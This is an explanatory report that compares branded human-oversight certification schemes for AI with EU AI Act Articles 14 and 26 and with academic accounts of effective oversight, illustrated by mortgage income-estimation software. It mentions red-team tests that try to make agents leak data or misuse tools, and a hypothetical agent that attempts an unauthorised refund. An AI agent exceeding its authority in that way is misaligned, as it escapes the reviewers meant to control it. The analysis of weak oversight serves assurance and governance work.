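# Checking Commercial Human-Oversight Assurance Schemes for AI Against Independent Standards

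## What a human-oversight assurance scheme claims

Human-oversight assurance means checking that people effectively supervise an AI system and vouching for this to others. It takes the form of certificates, seals and audit frameworks, which often also cover security, documentation and testing. In a branded scheme, a private organisation owns the requirements and assessment rules and sells them under a name or mark. Buyers of AI software use such schemes to reduce the checking they have to do themselves.

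In June 2026 MISMO (2026), the standards organisation for US real estate finance, released FRAME, a framework to help mortgage companies govern their use of AI. In August it added a certificate for mortgage software that contains AI. According to National Mortgage Professional's *MISMO Gives Lenders A New Test For Mortgage AI Vendors* (2026), the assessment rates the risk of each AI use within a product separately, considering its possible effect on consumers, compliance exposure, influence over decisions and operational risk. It then covers the governance controls, documentation, testing, oversight and monitoring behind each use, and the evidence determines the product's designation level.

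Suppose that a lender buys certified software that reads payslips and tax returns and proposes a figure for a borrower's income. An underwriter accepts or corrects the figure, and the loan decision depends on it. The lender learns very little about that underwriter from the certificate, which covers the vendor's governance practices within the scope of the assessment. National Mortgage Professional warns lenders not to treat it as a guarantee of every output or as a substitute for their own vendor management. The vendor may have designed a good review screen, but the underwriter works to the lender's deadlines and with the lender's settings. The word "oversight" in the list is also ambiguous, since it could mean a person who checks income figures or a committee that supervises the vendor's AI programme.

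### People in, on and over the loop

Human oversight means arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can disregard, correct or stop what it does. This report calls the person with that job the reviewer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such arrangements for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a research framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so somebody has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Under this definition, the purpose of oversight is to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task.

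Organisations usually arrange oversight in one of three ways, or mix them. A person "in the loop" approves each output before it takes effect, like an underwriter at the lender who must accept every income figure. A person "on the loop" lets the system act by default but monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong, like a team leader who watches figures go through automatically and can pull a file. People "over the loop" review results afterwards in bulk, like a quality-control group that samples last month's loans.

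*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the drawbacks of each arrangement. Approving every output gives the strongest control but is slow, and under heavy volume reviewers start rubber-stamping outputs. Monitoring preserves speed but requires vigilance, which fades, and a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Bulk review handles large volumes, but harm to an individual borrower is discovered late. The paper recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with individual approval above a certain value or for vulnerable people.

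The meaning of "human oversight" is not fully settled. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for technical and operational measures that act before or during the system's operation, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. By their definitions, much of what vendors sell as human oversight is control. Their example is an automated factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. Management can describe the same line as an automated process with outside oversight or as a single system with a person in the loop. Two certificates for human oversight may therefore cover different jobs. A remedy in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) would carry over well. The auditor records how much power the person has, from only looking at results, to intervening while the system runs, to having the final say over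 its actions.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the "human in the loop" metaphor for deployed decision systems. They trace it to robotics, where sensors fed a controller that sent instructions back to the machine, so a person in that circuit had a definite position. A loan decision has no comparable return path. They think the phrase therefore reassures people without specifying what the human does or achieves, much as "greenwashing" does for environmental claims. Their argument is about language, and they do not measure how often a reassuring label hides an idle reviewer. But they propose asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect, which is a good test for any certificate.

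### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most fully developed account of what a reviewer needs in order to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action open to them would avert it, they know about both the risk and the action, they are able to carry the action out, and they want to. Sterz and colleagues call these four conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

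Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. People who can only observe lack it, as do people with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or review decisions that are ignored by default in their workplace. The lender's underwriter would have a pseudo-option if the software silently restored its own income figure the next time it synchronised the file.

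Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. An underwriter who sees only the final figure has little epistemic access, but seeing the payslips as well gives them more if they have time to read them. People who see the machine's answer first tend to notice the facts that agree with it, so some designs show the answer only after the reviewer has formed a view.

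Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. Fitting intentions are those suited to the role. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must guard against unfair rejections and invite only the best candidates, duties that may conflict. An underwriter whose bonus depends on the number of loans closed is in a similar position.

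Some measures help with one condition and damage another. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report whenever they override the system may let a doubtful output pass because they cannot easily explain their doubt. An auditor might well count those reports as a sign of good governance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends documenting the reason for agreement as well as for disagreement. Reviewers then at least face no extra paperwork for disagreeing, but each file takes more work.

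The four conditions are a conceptual proposal. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if all four hold. They deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" open, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool have different requirements. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not settle how much is enough, so whoever writes a certification scheme has to decide that or leave it to each assessor. Under the proposal, a reviewer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so one without causal power cannot fairly be blamed for a bad loan, even after signing off on it.

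Gaube and colleagues build on this account and bring it closer to something an auditor could use. They divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available to reviewers, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires a feasible action and reviewers with the authority, skill and willingness to take it. Gaube and colleagues also consider oversight beyond the single reviewer, distinguishing real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers, for example, watch for a gradual decline in the model's accuracy, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

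The two accounts define "effective" differently. Sterz and colleagues define it by the reviewer's position, so an assessor could check all four conditions without counting errors. Gaube and colleagues assess it by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. That can mean that the person takes over safely when the system fails, detects its errors, or, most demandingly, performs better with the AI than either would alone. The second definition is harder to certify but closer to what the lender wants to know, since testing whether an underwriter has "sufficient" knowledge to spot a wrong income figure means seeing whether they spot one.

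### Who stands behind a certificate

Conformity assessment means checking something against stated requirements. EA (2023), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, defines a scheme as a documented and publicly available set of requirements that specifies what is assessed, what it must fulfil and how assessors establish that it does. The scheme owner develops and maintains the scheme. The certification body assesses a client against it and issues the certificate. The accreditation body assesses the certification body and formally recognises it as competent and impartial for that task.

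In the lender's case, MISMO is the scheme owner, the software vendor is the client, and the lender is the buyer, which relies on the certificate but took no part in the assessment. One organisation can hold more than one role, because EA allows certification bodies, manufacturers and manufacturers' associations to own schemes and bars only national accreditation bodies. A buyer therefore needs to find out who assessed the product as well as whose name is on the mark.

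The terms for an assessment's result also have fixed meanings, set by ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary standard that ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) page lists as confirmed in 2025. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have been shown to be met. It is called a declaration when the vendor makes it about its own product, and certification when an independent third party makes it. A third party's attestation that an assessing body is competent is instead called accreditation. *Attestation*, a Gaia-X glossary entry, reproduces the definition with a note that an attestation alone gives no contractual or other legal guarantee.

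An audit gathers evidence and can lead to any of these statements or to none. Lenders can also question vendors themselves. Chrisman Commentary (2026) describes a letter, drafted by the law firm Brody Gapp, that lenders use to ask vendors what their AI features do and what evidence exists of testing, security and human oversight. The standard has no specific term for an attestation made by a buyer.

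Sellers do not always follow this usage. IFA Magazine's *Mortgage Magic™ achieves “Triple ISO” status with new AI Safety Certification* describes a British mortgage platform's three certificates as "ISO accreditations". If a vendor calls its certificate an accreditation, the buyer may think that an accreditation body has approved the product. Even when an accreditation body has accredited the certification body, EA states that its acceptance of a scheme implies no judgement on the scheme's usefulness. The scheme owner has to show that usefulness through scheme validation, a documented analysis of whether the requirements and methods suit the purpose.

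It also matters what a certificate covers. Mortgage Magic's new certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which covers how an organisation runs its AI work. The company's chief executive, Tanjir Sugar, nonetheless said the certificate "proves" that the platform's AI is effective, accountable, transparent and safe. Ben Huckel, co-founder of the underwriting-software company Send, made a similar claim in a statement carried by FF News, saying that certification to the same standard ensures Send's AI agents have human oversight "built in". A management system can make such results more likely, but an organisation can run its AI programme well and still sell a product whose errors are hard to spot.

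Product certification comes closer. This category includes MISMO's certificate and Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*, a seal for products with embedded AI, which its owner presents as confirmation of a governance and compliance review. People can also be certified. IAPP, a privacy and AI governance association, offers an exam for AI governance professionals (IAPP, 2024). The lender could have a certified vendor, a certified product and a certified compliance officer, and still have no evidence about the underwriter who checks income figures on a busy afternoon. *Keeping an Eye on AI* ties oversight to a specific task, with particular software, people and working conditions, and none of the three certificates covers that combination.

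### Provided for, carried out, effective

A certificate of human oversight can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the arrangements for oversight exist, such as a review step, a named reviewer, a button to reject the output, and a written procedure. A stronger claim is that reviewers follow the procedure on each file throughout a given period. The third, which buyers tend to take the certificate to mean, is that oversight catches errors.

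An assessor can establish provision largely from documents and a demonstration of the software. The lender may have every required feature and still do little review. It may have switched off the mandatory approval step to save time, or its underwriters may accept figures in batches at the end of the month. The vendor's assessor would have no reason to notice, because the assessor examined the product as the vendor supplies it. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set, causal power is the easiest to support with documents, since a working override function either exists or does not. An assessor can learn very little from documents about a reviewer's attention or motives.

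Even if the underwriters open every file and record a decision on each, the review log does not show how many errors they catch. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software proposes 1,000 income figures in a month, of which 40 are wrong, and the underwriters change 30. If all 30 changes are to wrong figures, the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, is 75 per cent. If only 6 are to wrong figures and the other 24 are to correct ones, the detection rate is 15 per cent, and the underwriters have wrongly overridden 2.5 per cent of the correct figures. The log contains 1,000 decisions and 30 changes in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody must know which figures were wrong, for instance by planting files with known answers.

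This is why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for evaluations of oversight to measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, not just whether an approval step exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests consume resources and have to cover many different settings. A scheme owner who wants an affordable product therefore has a reason to stop at the checklist. That need not be dishonest, so long as the certificate claims only that oversight measures are in place. The harm comes when a buyer takes it as evidence that the oversight works, and *READY or Not* (2026) notes that mandated oversight can give false assurance where reviewers are unable to perform the check.

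Oversight can also be effective without being documented. An experienced underwriter may catch most wrong figures without a written procedure, but the lender could not document that oversight and would lose it when the underwriter left. A good detection rate also does not generalize far beyond the people and software it was measured with. *READY or Not* proposes reporting results for a specific combination of people and AI instead of certifying the AI alone. If the vendor measured its rate with its own trained staff on last year's version of the software, the lender, with new recruits and an updated model, would have to measure again.

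## What branded schemes require and what their assessors examine

HITRUST, AIUC-1, Nemko's AI Trust Mark, GCAIS-STD-006 and FP Certified all cover human oversight, wholly or in part. None of their published versions requires an assessor to measure how many AI errors a reviewer catches. Some require a working way to intervene, and two call for records of people using it. To compare the schemes, a buyer has to check what each requirement covers, whether it is compulsory, what evidence the assessor accepts and how long the result remains valid. Most public descriptions of these schemes come from scheme owners, certification bodies and certified vendors. They are good evidence of what the sellers promise, but they reveal little about how thoroughly anyone checks it.

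### HITRUST: an override scored on five levels

HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certificates are common in health care, covers human operators in its requirements for AI security. Under requirement 12.09abAISecSystem.3, the design of the AI application must let operators evaluate the model's outputs before relying on them and intervene in actions that the model initiates, such as sending an email or modifying a record. Clients cannot omit this requirement from any HITRUST assessment that includes the security of AI systems. At the mortgage lender, an assessor would check that an underwriter can see a proposed income figure before anyone relies on it and can stop the software from changing the file.

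HITRUST groups the requirement with audit logging and monitoring. The requirement's sources include the entries on overreliance and excessive agency in lists of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security community. Overreliance is close to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. HITRUST addresses it by giving operators the opportunity to check an output, but the requirement does not cover whether they do.

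The assessor scores the client on five levels. For "policy", the assessor looks for a policy, written or undocumented, on each of the two elements. For "procedure", the assessor looks for a description of how to carry them out. For "implemented", the assessor reviews the application to confirm that an operator can evaluate outputs and intervene, using samples where possible. For "measured", the assessor examines the client's own metrics, and for "managed", how often the client applied a risk-treatment process to the problems it found.

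The check on implementation is a strength because an assessor who tries the override will notice if it does nothing, which rules out the crudest of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues describe. The measured level requires less than its name suggests. HITRUST's example metric indicates whether the application allows operators to evaluate outputs and intervene, and a client could produce it by confirming every quarter that the review screen still works. HITRUST also mentions reviews, tests or audits of the controls' effectiveness. A client could use those to plant wrong outputs and count how many its operators catch, but the requirement does not oblige it to.

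A client that measures nothing can still score well. HITRUST sets out its scoring in a separate rubric, so the requirement alone does not yield a number, but the arithmetic is simple. If a client earns full marks for policy, procedure and implementation and none for the other two levels, its score out of 100 is

100 − (weight of "measured" + weight of "managed").

With five equal weights of 20, the client scores 60. With weights of 15, 20, 40, 10 and 15, which favour implementation, it scores 75. Both sets of weights are illustrative, and the real score depends on the edition of the rubric in force at the time of the assessment. The client might also keep some marks for "managed" by dealing with problems that its customers report. A lender should therefore ask for the score on each level. Even full marks on all five would mainly support the weakest claim, that the software provides for oversight,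 because both elements concern the application's design.

### AIUC-1: optional human review

AIUC-1 certifies AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through other software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures such agents, launched it in 2025. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, had partnered with AIUC. According to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), their joint product combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established report on a service provider's controls. In November, the software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

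AIUC's certificate covers an identified agent system. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, lists the controls related to human oversight and reproduces the scheme's requirements as released on 15 July. AIUC divides each requirement into what a client should do and what it may do, and calls the second part supplemental. Some requirements are entirely optional.

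| AIUC-1 control | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C007 | Criteria for high-risk outputs, and automatic detection of them | Optional |
| C007.3 | Reviewers, escalation, response times and recorded decisions for flagged outputs | Supplemental part of an optional requirement |
| C009 | Means for users to pause, stop or redirect the system and to report problems | Optional |
| C005.2 | Rules on when flagged content needs human review | Supplemental |
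| D003.4 | Human approval before sensitive actions | Supplemental |
| E015.2 | Logs of an agent's full chain of actions, including human approvals | Supplemental |

A vendor appears able to earn the certificate without organising any human review of what its agent does. Even a vendor that selects C007 ("Flag high risk outputs for human review") only has to define such outputs and detect them automatically. The people who review them belong to the supplemental part, so flagged outputs could sit in a queue that nobody reads. C009 is limited in a different way, because it gives the power to intervene to users, who may be a chatbot's customers rather than people with a duty to supervise it. At the lender, the underwriter is both user and supervisor, so C009 would be useful there. Its requirement that the stop and feedback functions be accessible, for example by keyboard or screen reader, would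 also help.

The compulsory parts of AIUC-1 limit the harm that an unsupervised agent can cause. They restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and require logs of its tool calls. The client must also have plans for security breaches and harmful outputs, with staff responsible for them. The examples of what these plans might include mention the ability to freeze the system. A named person must approve major changes, such as a new model. Most of this is control by Manheim and Homewood's definitions, and the human part is mainly supervision of the vendor's programme.

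myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, a catalogue entry for C007, lists the evidence that a vendor typically submits. For the criteria, it is a policy that defines high-risk outputs, for instance by setting thresholds for financial advice. For detection, it is a screenshot of code, of a configuration file or of the rules that trigger a flag. For human review, it can be a workflow document or the settings of a ticketing system, with the assigned reviewers and the target response times. An assessor could accept all of this without seeing a single review. The entry seems to reproduce an earlier release, because it lacks a phrase about regularly reviewing the workflow's effectiveness that appears in the July text. The new phrase is an improvement, although it too is supplemental and leaves the method to the client.

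### How AIUC-1 divides testing from auditing

AIUC-1 combines technical tests of the agent, which AIUC runs, with an assessment of controls by external auditors whom AIUC has accredited. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry for sales-coaching software, describes these assessments as quarterly red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and annual reviews of operational, legal and technical controls.

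Schellman was the first firm that AIUC authorised as an assessor, and its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process in order. AIUC first looks for gaps in the client's policies, safeguards and testing, and then helps the client to close them. Next it attacks the agent with realistic scenarios, such as prompts designed to make it leak data or misuse a tool. The auditor's examination comes last. Schellman estimates that the whole process takes around four to eight weeks. BSI, the British certification company, delivers only the operational controls audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. That audit covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls, so BSI's name next to an AIUC-1 certificate does not mean that BSI tested the agent.

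Auditors describe AIUC-1 differently. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says AIUC-1 is the only certification that requires the auditor to review production code, configuration and logs, and that exposes the agent to thousands of adversarial prompts. Production logs could show whether people approved actions and how quickly, but only if the client records approvals, which AIUC-1 treats as supplemental. Schellman lists human review of flagged outputs among the things AIUC-1 assesses, but doesn't mention that AIUC makes this review optional.

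The tests are demanding on technical matters. At least every three months, third parties must test the agent for harmful outputs, out-of-scope answers, invented facts and unsafe tool calls. AIUC gives the Financial Stability Board a hypothetical case in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows that it has configured the permitted tools, limited transactions and kept records of tool calls. If it selected the supplemental control, it also shows that a person must approve sensitive actions. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

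Such a test might well reveal that the agent can issue a refund without waiting for approval, which a vendor would want to know. But it does not test the approver. If the agent sends a plausible but unjustified refund for approval and the approver clicks "yes", the approval control has operated as designed. To learn how often the approver accepts unjustified refunds, the tester would have to send some through the normal queue and record the approver's decisions.

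The two kinds of evidence are also updated at different intervals. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from a company that sells customer-service agents, the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that technical testing takes place at least every three months. The myctrl.tools entry lists the check on flagging and human review as due every 12 months. If a vendor halved its review team in the second month, the quarterly tests of the agent would probably not reveal it, and the auditor might learn of it only at the next annual audit.

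In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that documentation alone can satisfy controls in two of the scheme's domains, safety and society. The safety domain contains C007 and C009, but it also contains three requirements for quarterly third-party tests, so his warning does not hold for every control there. It is well founded for human review, because the typical evidence for C007 is two sets of documents and a screenshot.

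Zeltser is also concerned about scope. He writes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. If the scope is given only as "the agent", he thinks the certificate probably does not cover what the buyer uses. The lender would need a scope that names the income software, its version and the systems it connects to.

AIUC largely agrees about the limits of certificates. It told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certification can inform a financial institution's checks, but does not by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled at that institution. It distinguished certification from assurance about a specific deployment, which covers whether that deployment's controls are well designed and operate effectively. For agents, it recommended that staff be able to pause the system and that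 the pause be tested. This goes further than its own scheme, in which the requirement for a stop function is optional and does not mention such a test.

### Nemko: the processes behind the product

For the AI Trust Mark, Nemko's assessors mainly examine how a company develops and deploys its product. Nemko Digital states in a webinar summary that the assessment does not cover "the algorithms themselves", and on its product page it also excludes direct tests of a model's accuracy, bias or explainability. An assessor who never runs the model cannot tell how often it errs or how easy its errors are to notice, and so does not know what a human reviewer would have to catch.

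Nemko Digital describes its human-oversight criterion in one sentence, as ensuring that appropriate oversight measures are in place to prevent potential harms. The company does not say on that page what makes a measure appropriate, although it lists oversight mechanisms and user-interface design among the things it assesses. Assessing these could be valuable, since an assessor who looks closely at the lender's software might object that the screen shows the proposed income without the payslips. However, the published process consists of an initial assessment, a document review, an evaluation against the criteria and a check of alignment with regulations and standards. It includes no session in which a reviewer works on cases.

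Nemko sorts products into three risk levels, from R1 (low) to R3 (high), and says that assessing a high-risk system typically takes 10 to 12 weeks. The mark is valid for two years, with a shorter assessment after the first year. Clients can choose which elements to have assessed, so two products with the same seal may have passed different assessments. A notation on the mark shows which elements Nemko validated. A buyer can verify a certificate's status in Nemko's public database, and should check that the notation includes human oversight. If it does, the mark supports the claim that the company has arranged for oversight.

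### GCAIS-STD-006: a standard devoted to human oversight

GCAIS (2026) deals with nothing but human oversight in its standard GCAIS-STD-006. The standard covers AI systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, and it names creditworthiness as an example. It does not demand human review of every output. Version 1.1, of February 2026, contains five requirements for the organisation:

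- It keeps a register of the AI systems that produce such decisions, with the people affected, and reviews it at least every 12 months.
- It defines triggers, such as a low confidence score, that require human review before anyone acts on an output. It builds them into the software as well as into its procedures, and specifies who may carry out the review.
- It provides an override mechanism with which authorised staff can reverse or modify an output, and tests it at least every 12 months.
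- It keeps an audit trail of human interventions for at least 36 months, with the date, the reviewer, the outcome and the reason.
- It documents an escalation path for cases that a reviewer cannot resolve, and updates it within 10 business days when the responsible staff change.

Besides documents, the assessment criteria for GCAIS-STD-006 cover how the client has implemented the triggers in the system's configuration, tests of the override, and a sample of the audit trail. Triggers that are documented but not implemented count as non-compliant, a rule missing from the first version a month earlier. GCAIS-STD-006 is thus at least as strict as HITRUST about a working override, and stricter than AIUC-1, where the comparable controls are optional.

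A client can meet all five requirements even if its reviewers catch no errors, because none of the requirements sets a detection rate or obliges the client to measure one. In the invented month, the lender's software proposed 1,000 income figures, 40 of them wrong. If every figure triggered a review and the underwriters accepted all 1,000, the lender could still have a current register, working triggers, a tested override and an up-to-date escalation path. Its audit trail would also be complete, because the standard requires entries only for interventions and there were none. If the underwriters had changed 30 figures, an assessor could use the recorded reasons to judge whether those changes were justified, but the errors they missed would be among the 970 files without an entry.

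The scope also allows an organisation to apply the requirements in reduced form if the system is clearly advisory and qualified people decide independently. The lender could argue that its software only proposes a figure and that the underwriter decides. An assessment of oversight ought to find out whether the underwriter really decides independently, but the lender could answer that question itself, in its own risk classification, before the assessment begins.

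It is not clear who publishes GCAIS-STD-006. The document says that a Standards Board adopted the first version by a resolution of 18 January 2026, but it does not name the board's members or the organisation behind the initials. A companion standard, which sets minimum safety requirements for organisations that deploy AI, carries the same initials. GCAIS-STD-006 names no certification body and gives no period of validity for certificates. The 24-month cycle stated at the top is for revising the text. The five requirements would make a reasonable internal checklist for a lender. If a vendor presents a certificate of conformity with them, the lender should ask who did the assessment and who is responsible for the standard.

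### FP Certified: a ranking of evidence

The seller of FP Certified, a scheme for AI agents, advertises it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. On agentcertified-eu.pages.dev, the seller describes seven scored dimensions, two of which deal with human oversight. "Governance", worth 16 of 100 points, covers senior accountability, oversight roles, training and incident handling. "Autonomy Envelope", worth 14, covers what the agent may do without human approval and whether the override exists, is accessible and has been tested. Oversight accounts for at most 30 points. The seller says a high score on one of these dimensions cannot make up for failure on the other.

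The scheme's most useful feature is its ranking of evidence. Operational records come first, such as logs of monitoring, escalated problems and occasions when staff overrode the agent or set its output aside. Training records come second, tests of the override third, and procedures and role descriptions last. According to the seller, procedures and role descriptions are insufficient by themselves. An organisation that has run an agent for six months without any oversight records has a significant gap, whatever its written procedures contain. Assessors also look for common failures, such as an untrained successor to a reviewer who left, or an override that the vendor documented but the customer never set up. The lender's switched-off approval step would be one such failure.

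If assessors follow the ranking, FP Certified can support the second claim, that people carry out the oversight, better than the other four schemes, though this relies on the seller's account of its own product. Even the strongest tier consists of records of activity. A log with many overrides shows that reviewers are active, but some overrides may be needless changes to correct outputs, and the log does not show which wrong outputs reviewers accepted. None of the four tiers includes results from a test with known errors, which would be stronger evidence than any of them.

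### The evidence compared

The last column of the table gives the strongest of the three claims (provided for, carried out, effective) that an assessment can support if the assessor follows the published description.

| Scheme | Policies and procedures | Working control | Records of human review | Test of whether reviewers catch errors | Validity | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | Yes | Yes, the assessor reviews the application | Not specified | No | Not set in the requirement | Provided for |
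| AIUC-1 | Yes | Optional for human review; quarterly tests cover the agent | Supplemental | No | 12 months, with retests every three | Provided for, if the client selected the controls |
| Nemko AI Trust Mark | Yes | Review of oversight measures, without model tests | Not specified | No | Two years, with a check after one | Provided for |
| GCAIS-STD-006 | Yes | Yes, the assessor tests the override | Sample of recorded interventions | No | None given | Carried out, in part |
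| FP Certified | Yes, as the weakest evidence | Records of override tests | Yes, as the strongest evidence | No | None given | Carried out |

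## Public requirements for human oversight that a scheme can be compared with

FP Certified claims that a scheme demonstrates compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. To check a claim like this, a buyer has to compare the scheme with the public text. Article 14 is part of a binding law, but it does not apply yet and its terms are general. European standards bodies are drafting a standard that would turn the article into technical requirements. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have published a standard on AI management and are preparing a guide to human oversight.

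### Article 14, duty by duty

Under the Act, the provider places an AI system on the market and the deployer uses it. If the mortgage lender were in the EU, the vendor of the income software would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the vendor has therefore classified its software as high-risk, Article 14 mainly binds the vendor.

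The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under the first paragraph, the vendor must design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This purpose can differ from the buyer's. A lender, for example, worries most about income figures that are too high, whereas an applicant may lose a loan because of one that is too low. A scheme that judges oversight by the losses it prevents for the buyer could miss the errors that matter most under Article 14.

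The third paragraph requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The vendor can build them into the product, identify measures for the lender to carry out, or do both. For example, the vendor could lock each loan file until an underwriter has accepted the income figure, and state in the instructions that a second underwriter should check self-employed borrowers. An assessor who examines only the product can test the lock and read the instruction, but can't tell whether the lender follows it.

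The fourth paragraph lists what the vendor must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. An underwriter might need to know that the software often misreads handwritten payslips.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias (overreliance on the output).
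- (c) Interpret the output correctly. An underwriter must be able to tell whether a proposed income is before or after tax.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the income software, that might mean returning unfinished files to manual processing.

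Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, points (a) and (c) cover epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) cover causal power. Point (b), on awareness of automation bias, covers self-control only indirectly, and none of the points covers the reviewer's intentions. A vendor could therefore fulfil all five points even when the reviewer is an exhausted underwriter whose bonus depends on closing loans.

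The fifth paragraph contains the only fixed number in Article 14. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 sets no detection rate for these two people or any other reviewer.

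### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the lender's duties. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by the German electrical engineering association, lists further tasks: the lender must follow the vendor's instructions, implement the oversight measures, make sure input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

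The legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, finds the Act unclear about what it specifically requires of those who use AI. "Necessary" support, for instance, could mean a help desk, or enough time for an underwriter to read an applicant's payslips. A scheme can help if it makes such words concrete, for example by requiring that the underwriter can change a figure without a manager's consent.

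A certificate for staff training has to be compared with two different duties in the Act. Article 4, as amended in 2026, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee any specific level. A general online course might meet that duty, but it would not meet Article 26's requirement for competent overseers if the underwriters still could not judge an income figure.

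### Why awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce

Point (b) is the part of Article 14 most relevant to whether reviewers catch errors. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find no explanation in the legislative history for why it names only automation bias.

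Laux and Ruschemeier object first to how the Act divides responsibility. Psychological research traces automation bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and whether people are accountable for the result. The vendor controls the interface and the instructions, while the lender controls most of the rest. Only the vendor has an explicit duty to address the bias, although it occurs at the lender. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26, because the "necessary" competence and support it requires should depend on what Article 14 treats as important. Until a court or regulator confirms this reading, a lender can dispute it.

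They also see a considerable risk that vendors will treat the duty as a requirement to give notice. A sentence in the manual warning users not to rely too much on the software would then suffice, and a scheme's assessor could check for it in a minute. Stronger measures could make reviewers reject too many outputs, for example if a cautious vendor attached a doubtful message to every one. Those mistakes would harm both the lender and the loan applicants. A scheme that assesses automation bias therefore also needs the false-override rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject or change.

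Proving a breach is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument a vendor might make that it supplied the information and is not responsible for what an underwriter keeps in mind. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they reason, and that requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures worked. On their reading, automation bias could be evidence of a breach. But one accepted error rarely proves bias, because the underwriter may have misread a document or lacked the information to notice the error. Establishing bias usually takes many decisions, and re-enacting the process in an experiment afterwards would probably be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and look for signs of inattention, such as time stamps showing very quick approvals.

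People may disagree about the correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider sets a fairness threshold: the selection rate for a minority group must be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75 per cent, which is below the threshold. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and selecting one more woman would have made the two rates equal. If provider, employer and court disagree about fairness, nobody can easily say whether a reviewer who accepted the list was biased. This difficulty is much smaller for an income figure, which a second underwriter can recalculate from the payslips.

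The step from bias to breach seems less secure to me than the rest of the argument.

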